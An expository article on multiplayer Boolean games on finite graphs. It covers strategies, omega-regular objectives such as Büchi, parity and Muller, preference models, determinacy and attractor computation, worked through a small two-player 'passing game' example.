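# Boolean games on graphs: players, shared vertices and win-or-lose goals over infinite plays

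## The model: a shared graph, one token and players who own vertices

In a Boolean game on a graph, several players move one token along the edges of a finite graph forever, and each player wins or loses depending on the infinite path the token takes. Every vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge whenever the token reaches that vertex. The games are called Boolean because each player's payoff is either 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. The same path can be a win for every player or for none. The concepts come from game theory, but most people who study these games are theoretical computer scientists, who use them to model systems that must keep reacting to their surroundings for as long as they run.

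Some researchers call these games "qualitative", as in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (2026), to distinguish them from games with numerical payoffs. "Boolean game" is also the name of a different model, in which each player sets the values of some propositional variables and wants a certain formula to be true.

### The definition

Brihaye, Goeminne and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained existence problem for weak subgame perfect equilibria with ω-regular Boolean objectives*, define a multiplayer Boolean game as a tuple G = (Π, V, (Vᵢ), E, (Gainᵢ)), with these parts:

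- Π = {1, …, n} lists the players, of whom there are finitely many.
- V contains the vertices, again finitely many, and E ⊆ V × V the directed edges between them; at least one edge leaves every vertex.
- (Vᵢ) is a partition of V among the players: Vᵢ holds the vertices that player i owns, and every vertex lies in exactly one Vᵢ.
- Gainᵢ is a function for each player i that assigns 0 or 1 to every infinite path.

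Player i's objective, Objᵢ, is the set of infinite paths to which Gainᵢ assigns 1. The objective and the gain function determine each other, so either can be given. An objective might be to reach a given vertex, to avoid it, or to visit it infinitely often.

Bruyère, in *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs*, defines the same game as an arena plus one payoff function per player. The arena consists of the players, vertices, ownership and edges. This makes it convenient to keep the arena fixed and study what happens when the players' goals change. Bruyère also lets payoffs be any real numbers, and the Boolean game is the special case in which they are only 0 or 1.

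Every vertex has an outgoing edge, so the token can never get stuck. If a game would naturally end at some vertex, that vertex gets an edge to itself, and the token stays there forever. Every vertex also has exactly one owner, so exactly one player chooses each move.

The players share the graph and a single token. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, compares the model to snakes and ladders with one token that all the players move collectively. In chess each side has its own pieces, but here there is only one token, and any move changes its position for everybody. In the standard model the players also share information, because everyone sees the whole graph and every move so far. Each vertex belongs to only one player, and each player has their own objective, which may overlap with the others' objectives, contradict them or have nothing to do with them.

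Owning a vertex only gives a player the right to choose the token's next move from there. It doesn't make the vertex good for that player. Players need not alternate turns, because the owner of the vertex where the token lands moves next. One player may therefore move ten times in a row, or never again.

### The passing game

A small example will serve throughout. Two players, Ann and Bob, play on four vertices, a, b, s and t. Ann owns a and Bob owns b. From a the token can go to b or to s, and from b it can go back to a or on to t. The vertices s and t each have a single edge, which leads back to the same vertex. Ann wins if the token reaches t, and Bob wins if it reaches s. In symbols, with Ann as player 1 and Bob as player 2:

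V = {a, b, s, t}, E = {(a, b), (a, s), (b, a), (b, t), (s, s), (t, t)}.

The sets Vᵢ must cover every vertex, so s and t need owners too. It doesn't matter who owns them, because neither vertex offers a choice of move. Let Ann own s and Bob own t.

Ann wants the token to reach t, which it can do only along Bob's edge from b, and Bob wants it to reach s, which it can do only along Ann's edge from a. So each player can end the passing back and forth only by letting the other win.

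There are three kinds of play starting from a. In the table, k is any whole number 0 or greater, and (ab)ᵏ means ab written k times.

| Play from a | What happens | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| ababab… | Ann and Bob pass the token back and forth forever | (0, 0) |
| (ab)ᵏ a s s s … | after k round trips, Ann moves to s | (0, 1) |
| (ab)ᵏ a b t t t … | after k round trips, Ann passes once more and Bob moves to t | (1, 0) |

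Of the four payoff pairs, only (1, 1) does not occur, because the token cannot leave s or t and so cannot visit both. Exactly one play has payoffs (0, 0), while infinitely many have (0, 1) and infinitely many have (1, 0), one of each for every k.

The play ababab… also shows why payoffs are assigned to whole infinite paths. After any finite number of passes the token may still go to s or t, so only the complete path settles that both players lose. Bruyère uses a graph of the same shape, with two vertices in the middle and a dead end on either side, but the players face quite a different problem because the payoffs are numerical: (1, 1) for ending on the left, (2, 2) for ending on the right and (0, 3) for going back and forth forever.

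### Histories, strategies and outcomes

A play is an infinite sequence of vertices ρ = ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂… in which an edge leads from each vertex to the next ((ρₖ, ρₖ₊₁) ∈ E for every k). A history is a finite, non-empty sequence with the same property. In the passing game, aba is a history, but abs is not, because no edge runs from b to s. Histᵢ is the set of histories that end at a vertex of player i, where player i has to move. If the token starts at a, Ann has a real choice after a, aba, ababa and so on, and Bob has one after ab, abab, ababab and so on.

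A strategy of player i is a function σᵢ from Histᵢ to V that maps each such history to a vertex reachable from the current one by a single edge. It fixes in advance the player's move in every situation they could meet. "Always pass" is a strategy for Ann. So is "pass twice, then move to s", in which she goes to b after a and after aba, and to s after ababa and every longer history that ends at a.

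"Always pass" is a positional strategy, meaning that it depends only on the current vertex. "Pass twice, then move to s" is not positional, because Ann acts differently at the same vertex depending on what came before. Ann has only two positional strategies, one for each edge leaving a. But she has uncountably many strategies in total, even on a graph with four vertices, because a strategy specifies a two-way choice after each of infinitely many histories.

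A strategy must specify a move even after histories that the strategy itself rules out. If Ann follows the strategy "move to s at once", a token that starts at a never returns there, but the function must still have a value for the history aba. Two strategies may therefore count as different even if they differ only after histories that both rule out. These unused values determine what the other players would do if somebody departed from the plan.

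A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) consists of one strategy for each player. Together with a starting vertex v₀, it determines a single infinite play, called the outcome, which Brihaye and colleagues write as ⟨σ⟩ with v₀ as a subscript. The token starts on v₀. Each vertex has exactly one owner, whose strategy determines where the token moves next.

Suppose Ann's strategy is to pass twice and then move to s, and Bob's is always to pass back. The outcome from a is ababasss…, with payoffs (0, 1). If Bob instead moves to t whenever he can, the outcome is abttt…, with payoffs (1, 0), and Ann never uses the rest of her strategy.

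With positional strategies only, there are four profiles. If both players always pass, the outcome is ababab… with payoffs (0, 0). If Ann always passes and Bob moves to t, the outcome is abttt… with payoffs (1, 0). If Ann moves to s, the token never reaches b, so both of Bob's strategies give asss… with payoffs (0, 1). If the token starts at s instead, the only play is ssss…, and Bob wins whatever strategies the players choose.

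### From controllers to players with goals of their own

The model grew out of an engineering problem. A reactive system, such as an autopilot, an engine control unit or a medical device, runs continuously and has to respond to whatever its environment does. Computer scientists wanted a method that would take a specification of such a system and compute a controller guaranteed to meet it. As Bruyère recounts, they turned this into a two-player game between the system and the environment, on a graph whose vertices are the possible configurations. An infinite path is one complete course of their interaction, and the environment's goal is to break the specification. A correct controller exists exactly when the system has a winning strategy, and computing that strategy gives the controller.

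Brice's example is a hydroelectric dam. When the water is high, the dam's controller can either release some, which brings the level back to medium, or hold it. If the controller holds it, the environment moves next and can respond with rain and a flood. A controller that must avoid the flood therefore has to release water every time the level is high. The model treats the environment as an opponent because the guarantee has to hold in any weather.

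The same example shows why plays are infinite. No dam operates forever, but it is hard to put a limit on how many requests for power one will receive in its working life. A requirement such as "meet every request" should not depend on a guess about the last one, so the model lets plays go on forever.

Brihaye and colleagues name two limitations of this set-up that led researchers to games with more players. A real environment usually has a goal of its own, and assuming that it is purely hostile, though safe, can hide solutions. Suppose that in the passing game Bob also wins when the token reaches t. If Ann has to plan against a Bob who only wants to stop her, she has no winning strategy, since he can choose never to move to t. But if Bob pursues his own goal, he moves there at his first opportunity, and both of them win.

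The other limitation is that modern systems consist of several modules, each with its own specification, so a single "system" player is too coarse. Brice moves from the single dam to the whole electricity grid, with an operator, many consumers and competing producers. Their goals differ but are not directly opposed, and the grid's rules should ensure that a company does not profit from switching on its dam without a request. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) uses the term rational synthesis for the design problem that takes the components' separate objectives into account. When goals only partly conflict, a strategy that beats everyone else is often too much to require, so the central notion becomes the equilibrium, a strategy profile that no player has a reason to deviate from.

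### Four terms from complexity theory

Much of the research is about how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about such a game, given the graph written out in full with its owners and objectives. Four terms recur in the results.

A problem is in P, or solvable in polynomial time, if some algorithm answers it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if some algorithm answers it using an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it at least as hard as any of them.

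The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A question about games is NP-complete if it is as hard as satisfiability, meaning that each can be translated into the other in polynomial time.

This does not mean that the question needs exponential time, though many computer scientists did believe something similar about satisfiability. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward the exponential time hypothesis, which is that any algorithm for 3SAT, the version in which each clause joins at most three variables or their negations, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that take 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) steps. Cook (2026), in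 *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an 18-page elementary proof.

The gain is narrow, since the new exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n but faster than n^0.99. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. The speed-up also does not automatically carry over to other NP problems. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation into 3SAT produces too many variables. Whether P equals NP is still open, as Fortnow noted a week later in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards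 Optiland* (2026).

Proofs that a game problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete still hold, because they compare problems with one another and don't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Running-time estimates that did rely on it need a new basis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. They prove that most of the usual reasoning still works with a slightly smaller exponent. If a polynomial-time translation turns 3SAT formulas into games of proportional size, then under this hypothesis no algorithm solves the game problem in 2^(L^0.99) steps on inputs of length L. If the games grow with the square of the formula's size, no algorithm solves it in 2^(L^0.49)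 steps.

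## How an infinite play is scored 0 or 1

The usual rules for scoring an infinite play depend on only two sets of vertices. For a play ρ, Occ(ρ) contains the vertices the token visits at least once, and Inf(ρ) contains those it visits infinitely often. In the play abttt… of the passing game, Occ is {a, b, t} and Inf is {t}.

On a finite graph Inf is never empty, because an infinite play must visit at least one of the finitely many vertices infinitely often. Each vertex outside Inf is visited only finitely many times, so the token eventually stays within Inf and returns to each of its vertices infinitely often. In the passing game, Inf can only be {a, b}, {s} or {t}.

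### Objectives that need one set of vertices

Four common objectives need nothing more than a set F of vertices. Brihaye and colleagues define them as follows:

- Reachability: the token visits F at least once (Occ(ρ) ∩ F ≠ ∅).
- Safety: the token never visits F (Occ(ρ) ∩ F = ∅).
- Büchi, after the logician Julius Richard Büchi: the token visits F infinitely often (Inf(ρ) ∩ F ≠ ∅).
- Co-Büchi: the token visits F only finitely often, or never (Inf(ρ) ∩ F = ∅).

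The table scores three plays of the passing game with F = {b}. The notation x^ω means x repeated forever.

| Play | Occ | Inf | Reachability | Safety | Büchi | Co-Büchi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab)^ω | {a, b} | {a, b} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| abab t^ω | {a, b, t} | {t} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a s^ω | {a, s} | {s} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the play abab t^ω, the token visits b twice. A player with F = {b} therefore wins under reachability and loses under safety. The player also loses under Büchi, which requires infinitely many visits to F. Reachability and safety with the same F always give opposite payoffs, and so do Büchi and co-Büchi.

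Ann's goal in the passing game is the reachability objective with F = {t}, and Bob's is the one with F = {s}. Büchi objectives with the same two sets would give the same payoffs, because the token can never leave s or t. The choice between reachability and Büchi matters only when the token can leave F.

### Parity

A parity objective assigns every vertex a colour, which is a whole number from 1 to d. The player wins if the largest colour that appears infinitely often in the play is even. With the colours a = 1, b = 2, s = 3 and t = 4, three plays score as follows.

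| Play | Colours along the play | Colours seen infinitely often | Largest of these | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab)^ω | 1 2 1 2 1 2 … | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a s^ω | 1 3 3 3 3 3 … | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ab t^ω | 1 2 4 4 4 4 … | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Colours that appear only finitely often have no effect, however large they are. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) gives the example 1 2 4 7 5 7 5 3 6 3 6 3 6 …, which wins because only 3 and 6 appear infinitely often, although 7 appears twice near the start.

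The colours rank good and bad events, and an event with a larger colour outweighs all events with smaller ones. Suppose a server has colour 1 while it waits, 2 when it answers a request, 3 when it crashes and 4 when a technician repairs it. If it crashes only finitely often, it wins by answering infinitely many requests. If it crashes infinitely often, it wins only if the technician also repairs it infinitely often, however many requests it answers.

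Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with only two colours. For Büchi, colour the vertices of F with 2 and the rest with 1; for co-Büchi, colour F with 3 and the rest with 2. Adding 1 to every colour turns any parity objective into its opposite. Some definitions use the smallest recurring colour instead of the largest, but the two versions are equivalent because reversing the order of the colours translates one into the other.

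### Muller, Rabin and Streett

A Muller objective is the most general rule that depends only on what appears infinitely often in the play. Each vertex has a colour, and a family 𝓕 lists the winning sets of colours. The player wins if the set of colours that appear infinitely often is in 𝓕. In the explicit version, 𝓕 lists sets of vertices instead, and the player wins if Inf(ρ), the set of vertices visited infinitely often, is in 𝓕.

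Rabin and Streett objectives use pairs of vertex sets (G₁, R₁), …, (Gₖ, Rₖ). A player with a Rabin objective wins if, for at least one pair, the token visits Gⱼ infinitely often and Rⱼ only finitely often. A player with a Streett objective wins if, for every pair, the token visits Gⱼ only finitely often or Rⱼ infinitely often. With the same pairs, the two objectives give opposite payoffs on every play.

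Streett objectives can be read as conditions on requests and responses. If Gⱼ marks requests of type j and Rⱼ marks the responses to them, then any type requested infinitely often must also be answered infinitely often. This is slightly weaker than answering every request, because if a type is requested only finitely often, the last request may go unanswered and the player can still win.

Parity is a special case of Rabin with one pair for each even colour, where Gⱼ contains the vertices of colour 2j and Rⱼ those of any larger colour. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a Muller objective has a Streett form exactly when the union of any two winning sets is also winning. For a Rabin form, the union of any two losing sets must also be losing. For example, the objective of seeing both colour 1 and colour 2 infinitely often has a Streett form, but it has no Rabin form because the sets {1} and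 {2} lose and their union wins.

The length of the input can depend heavily on how 𝓕 is written down. Suppose a graph has twenty vertices, ten of colour 1 and ten of colour 2, and a player must see both colours infinitely often. 𝓕 has only one member, {1, 2}, if it is a list of colour sets, but a list of vertex sets must contain all (2¹⁰ − 1)² = 1,046,529 sets with at least one vertex of each colour. *Two new algorithms for solving Müller games and their applications* (2023) points out that an explicit list can be exponentially longer than the description of the graph.

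Complexity theory measures effort against the length of the input, so the same game can change complexity class when its input is written differently. If the input lists the winning sets by vertices, an algorithm by Florian Horn decides in polynomial time which of two directly opposed players can force a win. *Connectivity in the presence of an opponent* (2023) contrasts this with four other representations for which the question is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in PSPACE. *Weak Muller Conditions Make Delay Games Hard* (2022) also mentions a coNP-complete case, coNP being the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable certificates. A long list allows the algorithm more time without making the game easier, since a running time proportional to the input is already a million steps on the twenty-vertex graph.

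Brihaye and colleagues found the same split in games with many players. The problem is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that resists small changes of strategy and in which chosen players win and others lose. This is P-complete when Muller objectives are listed by vertices and NP-complete when they are listed by colours.

### Prefix-independence

An objective is prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite prefix never changes whether a play satisfies it, that is, if ρ is in the objective exactly when hρ is, for every finite sequence h. Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, Muller, Rabin and Streett objectives all have this property, because they depend only on which vertices or colours appear infinitely often, and a finite prefix does not change that.

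Reachability and safety are not prefix-independent. With F = {b}, the play ab t^ω wins under reachability, but removing its first two vertices leaves t^ω, which loses. Under safety, ab t^ω loses and t^ω wins. However, adding vertices to the beginning of a play preserves a reachability win, and removing vertices from the beginning preserves a safety win.

If all the objectives are prefix-independent, the payoffs still available after any history depend only on where the token is now. With reachability objectives, they also depend on which players have already won. Ten players with ten different targets can be in up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations at the same vertex, depending on which targets the token has visited. This record of past visits makes reachability awkward to compute with in games with many players, even though it looks like the simplest objective.

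### One repeating play can stand for many

Most graphs have far too many plays to list. Suppose the token can move from a vertex c to x or y, and returns to c from either. In one play, it moves to x on the k-th turn if the k-th binary digit of π is 0, and to y if it is 1. This play never settles into a repeating pattern. But both digits occur infinitely often, so its Occ and Inf are both {c, x, y}, the same as for the play (cxcy)^ω. Every objective defined so far therefore gives the two plays the same payoff.

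A lasso is a play with a finite beginning followed by one loop repeated forever. Brihaye and colleagues use the result that for every play on a finite graph, there is a lasso with the same first vertex, Occ and Inf, whose beginning and one round of its loop together take at most 2·|V|² moves, where |V| is the number of vertices.

We can see why by listing the vertices of Occ in the order the play first visits them. Between consecutive first visits, the play stays in Occ, and removing any cycles leaves a path of fewer than |V| moves. Joining these paths, and adding one more that leads into Inf, gives a beginning of at most |V|² moves. The loop is a tour of all the vertices in Inf that returns to its starting point, and it takes at most another |V|² moves.

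To decide whether some play makes Ann win and Bob lose, an algorithm therefore needs to consider only the short lassos. There may be exponentially many, but each is short enough to serve as a certificate, which is why many questions about these games are in NP.

### How parity encodes other objectives

The stand-in keeps Occ and Inf but not the order of events. Suppose that Bob wins exactly when the token ends at s after he has sent it back to Ann at least twice. Then he should lose the play aba s^ω and win ababa s^ω, but both have Occ = {a, b, s} and Inf = {s}, so no colouring of the four vertices can produce these outcomes.

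The two plays can be scored differently on a larger graph. Each of its vertices pairs an original vertex with the number of visits to b so far, recorded as 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means two or more. Examples are (a, 0) and (b, 1). The owner of a pair is the owner of its original vertex, and the counter changes automatically, so the players have the same choices as before. The pair (s, 2) gets colour 2 and every other pair gets colour 1, so the shorter play, which ends at (s, 1), loses and the longer one, which ends at (s, 2), wins. There are twelve pairs, ten of which the token can reach from (a, 0).

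The counter is a small automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads the play one vertex at a time and changes state according to what it reads. Omega-regular objectives are those that a finite automaton can recognise on infinite sequences. Bertrand and colleagues recall the theorem that each of them can be recognised by a deterministic parity automaton, in which the current state and the next vertex determine the next state. Pairing this automaton's states with the vertices of the graph, as in the example, therefore turns any omega-regular objective into a parity objective.

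The drawback is that the new graph has as many vertices as the old one multiplied by the number of states. If several players have such objectives, each objective needs its own automaton, and the numbers of states multiply. With ten players and three-state automata, the new graph needs up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of every vertex, each with ten colours, one per player.

For a Muller objective with d colours, the standard automaton keeps a list of the colours in order of their latest appearance. If the list is (4, 1, 2, 3) and the next colour is 2, the automaton moves 2 to the front, giving (2, 4, 1, 3). Because 2 was third, the automaton outputs 6 if the first three colours, {4, 1, 2}, are a winning set and 5 if they are not. In general, when the next colour is in place j, it outputs 2j if the first j colours are a winning set and 2j − 1 if they are not.

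This works because the recurring colours eventually fill the front of the list. If there are j of them, the first j places then hold exactly those colours, and the automaton fetches a colour from place j infinitely often but never from a later place. The largest number that it outputs infinitely often is therefore even exactly when the recurring colours form a winning set.

With d colours there are d! possible orders, so ten colours give 3,628,800 states, but often far fewer are needed. If the player has to see all ten colours infinitely often, ten states are enough, because the automaton only needs to remember which colour it is waiting for next. Bertrand and colleagues describe a general construction, due to Wiesław Zielonka, that adapts to the family 𝓕 and produces these smaller automata. The translation does not change who wins a two-player game, a fact that *History-Deterministic Parity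 Automata* (2025) also uses.

The larger graph can also raise a problem's computational complexity. Brice studied strong secure equilibria, in which no group of players can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. Deciding whether one exists with the required payoffs is PSPACE-complete if the colours are already on the graph. If each player's goal is given as a separate parity automaton, the problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

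### Why the plays are infinite

Suppose that a traffic light must keep turning green for pedestrians forever. A record of its first thousand changes cannot show whether it meets this requirement, since the light may get stuck at the next change or only then begin to work. A Büchi objective can express the requirement exactly only because it refers to the whole infinite play. With reachability, a history can prove a win, but it cannot prove a loss while F is still within reach. The reverse holds for safety, where a history can prove a loss, but not a win while the token can still enter F.

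The alternative is to stop after N moves and judge the result then, but this makes N one of the rules and distorts the requirement. For example, if a controller must follow every request with a supply of power, a request on move N comes too late for any supply. Either every controller can then fail through no fault of its own, or the rules must exempt late requests, in which case a controller that ignores them counts as correct. Players who know N can also plan backwards from the end.

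Every real system stops eventually, so a prefix-independent objective, taken literally, ignores everything that happens during the system's lifetime. For example, a traffic light that stays red for a century and then works properly forever would get payoff 1.

On a finite graph, a guarantee about infinite plays implies a time limit. Suppose a player has a positional strategy that ensures infinitely many visits to F whatever the others do. Then any |V| consecutive vertices of the play include at least one from F. Otherwise some vertex would occur twice among them, and the token would have gone round a cycle outside F. Since the strategy always makes the same choice at the same vertex, the other players could send the token round that cycle forever, and the player would lose.

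If the strategy uses a memory with m states, the same argument applies to pairs of a vertex and a memory state, and the deadline is m·|V|. Bertrand and colleagues show that finite memory is always enough when two players are directly opposed and the objective is a Muller objective. So if a traffic light's controller comes from such a game, the size of the graph limits how long the light can stay red.

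This answers only part of the objection. A model of a computer program may have many millions of vertices, and a deadline of that many moves may be worthless. The deadline also applies only to what a finite-memory strategy guarantees, not to every winning play. A play that visits F more and more rarely still scores 1 under Büchi. Anyone who cares about the time between visits needs a payoff that measures it.

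### What 0 and 1 cannot express

A Boolean objective divides all plays into two classes, and the player is indifferent among the plays within each class. In the passing game, Bob gets 1 whether the token goes to s at once or after a thousand round trips. A Boolean objective can include a fixed deadline. For example, "reach s within ten moves" is omega-regular because a counter up to ten can check it. But a Boolean objective can't express "the sooner the better", which needs a different value for each of the infinitely many possible arrival times.

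A 0/1 payoff also ignores degrees of success. On the graph with c, x and y, a player with the Büchi objective F = {x} gets 1 whether the token visits x on every second turn or only on turns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the players randomise, a player's expected payoff is the probability of winning, which does not measure partial success.

Scores of 0 and 1 also cannot rank more than two outcomes. Bob might like s best, but prefer Ann winning at t to passing the token forever. With only two scores, t must get the same score as one of the other two outcomes.

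A small extension gives each player several Boolean objectives and an order on the resulting tuples of 0s and 1s. Suppose Bob's first objective is to reach s and his second is to reach t. A play that ends at s has the tuple (1, 0), one that ends at t has (0, 1), and one in which passing never ends has (0, 0).

| Order on tuples | Rule | Bob's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | An earlier goal outweighs all later ones | s, then t, then endless passing |
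| Counting | More goals achieved is better | s and t level, both above endless passing |
| Componentwise | Better only if it gains a goal and gives up none | s and t both above endless passing, and not comparable with each other |

Tuples still distinguish only finitely many classes of plays, so they can rank goals but cannot measure speed.

Numerical payoffs can distinguish plays that reach the same target at different times. One such payoff is the number of moves before the token reaches the target, or infinity if it never does. Others put a weight on every edge. The discounted payoff of a play with weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … is w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + …, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1. If the edge from a to s has weight 1, all other edges have weight 0 and λ is 1/2, then a s^ω is worth 1, aba s^ω is worth 1/4 and ababa s^ω is worth 1/16, so Bob would rather reach s early.

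The mean payoff of a play is the long-run average of its weights, or the upper or lower limit of the averages if they do not converge. Suppose every move into x has weight 1 and every other move has weight 0. A play that visits x on every second turn has mean payoff 1/4, because each turn takes two moves. A play that visits x only on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has mean payoff 0. Both plays visit x infinitely often, so a Büchi goal for x scores both as 1.

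Numerical payoffs can't express undecided or circular preferences, because numbers are totally ordered. Algorithms for one payoff function also rarely work for another, which led Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025) to drop payoffs in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*. In their model, each player has a deterministic parity automaton that reads two plays together, one vertex of each per step, and accepts if the player prefers the second.

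To express that Bob wants to reach s as soon as possible, the automaton reads both plays in parallel until at least one has reached s. It accepts if only the second has reached s, and rejects otherwise. Given aba s^ω and a s^ω, it accepts after reading the pairs (a, a) and (b, s). Ordinary Boolean objectives also fit the model, since the automaton can check that the first play loses and the second wins. The orders on tuples fit too, as does discounting that divides the weight by a fixed whole number at each step.

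Suguman Bansal and colleagues had already proved that a finite automaton cannot compare mean payoffs. Intuitively, the gap between two running totals can grow without limit, and the automaton has only finitely many states to track it.

Such a preference need not be an order. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, mention a player who weighs cost, performance and reliability. If that player always prefers the option that is better on two of the three, the preferences can form a cycle. A preference can also depend on the past, as when a player prefers target B to target C only if the token has visited A. Each player's automaton is separate from the graph and from the other players' automata, so the description can be exponentially shorter than one that builds all the preferences into the graph.

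*Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) includes an intermediate model. Each player has finitely many possible payoffs, the plays with any given payoff form an omega-regular set, and the preference between payoffs can be any relation. A Boolean game is the case with two payoffs, 0 and 1, and a preference for 1 over 0.

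| How a player's preferences are stated | Speed | Long-run average | Ranking of several goals | Circular preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Boolean objective | no | no | no | no |
| Ordered tuple of Boolean objectives | no | no | yes | no |
| Numerical payoff | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Finitely many payoffs with any relation | no | no | yes | yes |
| Automaton that compares two plays | yes | no | yes | yes |

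A Boolean game with one player always has a best play, because either some play scores 1 or all plays score 0 and are equally good. This does not always hold in the richer models. The 2025 paper gives a one-player game in which the player can stay at a vertex as long as they like before moving to a target. The player wants to arrive as late as possible, but never arriving is the worst result. Waiting one more round improves any plan that reaches the target, so the game has no best play and therefore no equilibrium.

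With finitely many payoffs, an equilibrium always exists if each player's preference is a strict partial order, meaning that it is transitive and no payoff is preferred to itself. Without that condition, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, there is none when a single player chooses between two final vertices and prefers each to the other. When automata compare the plays, whether an equilibrium exists must be decided for each game, and the February 2026 paper proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

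## What one player can force against all the others

A player can win from some vertices whatever the others do. To find these vertices for Ann, we can treat all the other players as one opposing side. This side owns every vertex that Ann doesn't own, and it wins exactly the plays that Ann loses. The opponents all see the same history, so a joint strategy is just one ordinary strategy for each of them.

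A strategy for Ann is winning from a vertex v if every play that starts at v and follows the strategy lies in her objective. Her winning region is the set of vertices from which she has such a strategy. Each player's winning region comes from a separate two-sided game on the same graph, with that player on one side and all the others on the other.

Ann can force a win from any vertex in the region, whatever the other players do. She may well win from other vertices too, since in practice the others rarely all work against her. In an equilibrium, the opponents' joint strategy also serves as a threat against a player who departs from the agreed play.

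### Determinacy

If Ann has no winning strategy from v, then for each of her strategies the opponents have a reply that defeats it. That reply may depend on her strategy, which the opponents do not know in advance. The game is determined if, from every vertex where Ann has no winning strategy, the opponents have a single strategy that defeats all of hers.

In 1975 Donald Martin proved that two-sided games of this kind are determined whenever the objective is a Borel set. Borel sets are the sets we can build from sets of the form "all plays that begin with the history h" by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Büchi objectives are Borel because a play visits F infinitely often exactly when, for every k, it visits F after move k. Every omega-regular objective is Borel too.

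In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart published a much shorter proof for reachability. Suppose Ann cannot force a win after some history. If it is her move, she still cannot force a win after any move she makes, because otherwise she could start with that move. If it is an opponent's move, at least one move leaves her still unable to force a win. So the opponents can keep her unable to force a win forever. A visit to the target would give Ann a win, so the token never gets there.

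The same argument does not work for Büchi objectives, because even if Ann cannot force a win after any history of a play, the play can still visit F infinitely often if her opponents play badly. Martin's proof instead uses induction on the way the objective is built. It replaces the game with a much larger one in which the players also commit in advance to restrictions on their later moves. The objective is simpler in the larger game, and a winning strategy there translates into one for the original game.

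The theorem requires that only one player moves at a time. It fails for games in which players choose simultaneously.

### Attractors

On a finite graph we can compute the winning region for reachability by working backwards from the target. Let F be Ann's target and start with A₀ = F. Each step adds two kinds of vertices to Aₖ:

- Ann's vertices with at least one edge into Aₖ
- other players' vertices whose edges all lead into Aₖ

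The process stops when a step adds nothing. The result is Ann's attractor of F, and it is exactly her winning region.

In a graph with five vertices, Ann owns p and r, and Bob owns q. Edges go from p to q and h, from q to g and r, and from r to g and p, and g and h each have a loop. Ann wants to reach g.

| Step | New vertex | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | g | It is the target |
| 1 | r | Ann can move from r to g |
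| 2 | q | Bob can move only to g or r |
| 3 | p | Ann can move from p to q |

The vertex h never joins, because its only edge leads back to itself. Ann's winning region is {g, p, q, r}.

The steps also give Ann a strategy of always moving to a vertex that joined earlier. She moves from p to q and from r to g. Bob also has to move to a vertex that joined earlier, so the token reaches g in at most three moves. Ann can still lose without leaving her winning region. If she always moved from r back to p, Bob could keep the token going round p, q, r forever.

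If Bob owned r as well, he could move from q to r and from r to p, so no vertex would be added after step 0 and Ann's region would shrink to {g}. If a third player, Carol, owned q instead of Bob, Ann's region would stay the same, because the computation depends only on which vertices belong to Ann.

Outside the attractor, none of Ann's vertices has an edge into it, and every other vertex has at least one edge that stays outside. The vertices outside form a trap for Ann, because her opponents can keep the token there forever by always choosing such edges. This is another proof that reachability games are determined. It also shows that each side has a positional winning strategy from the vertices where it wins, and it solves safety games, in which the roles are reversed.

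The computation takes time proportional to the number of vertices and edges, because the algorithm looks at each edge only once. For each vertex that Ann doesn't own, the algorithm keeps a count of the edges that do not yet lead into the region. The count for q starts at 2, falls to 1 when g joins the region and to 0 when r joins, and then q joins.

In the passing game, Ann's target is t. The only edge into t from another vertex comes from b, but Bob owns b and can move to a instead, so b is not in Ann's region. Neither of Ann's edges from a leads to t, so a is not in it either. Her region is therefore {t}, where she has already won. Similarly, Bob's region is {s}, because Ann can always move from a to b instead of to s.

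So neither player can force a win from a or b. This is consistent with determinacy, which applies to each player's game separately. From a, Bob can make sure that Ann loses, and Ann can make sure that Bob loses. If both do so, the token goes back and forth forever.

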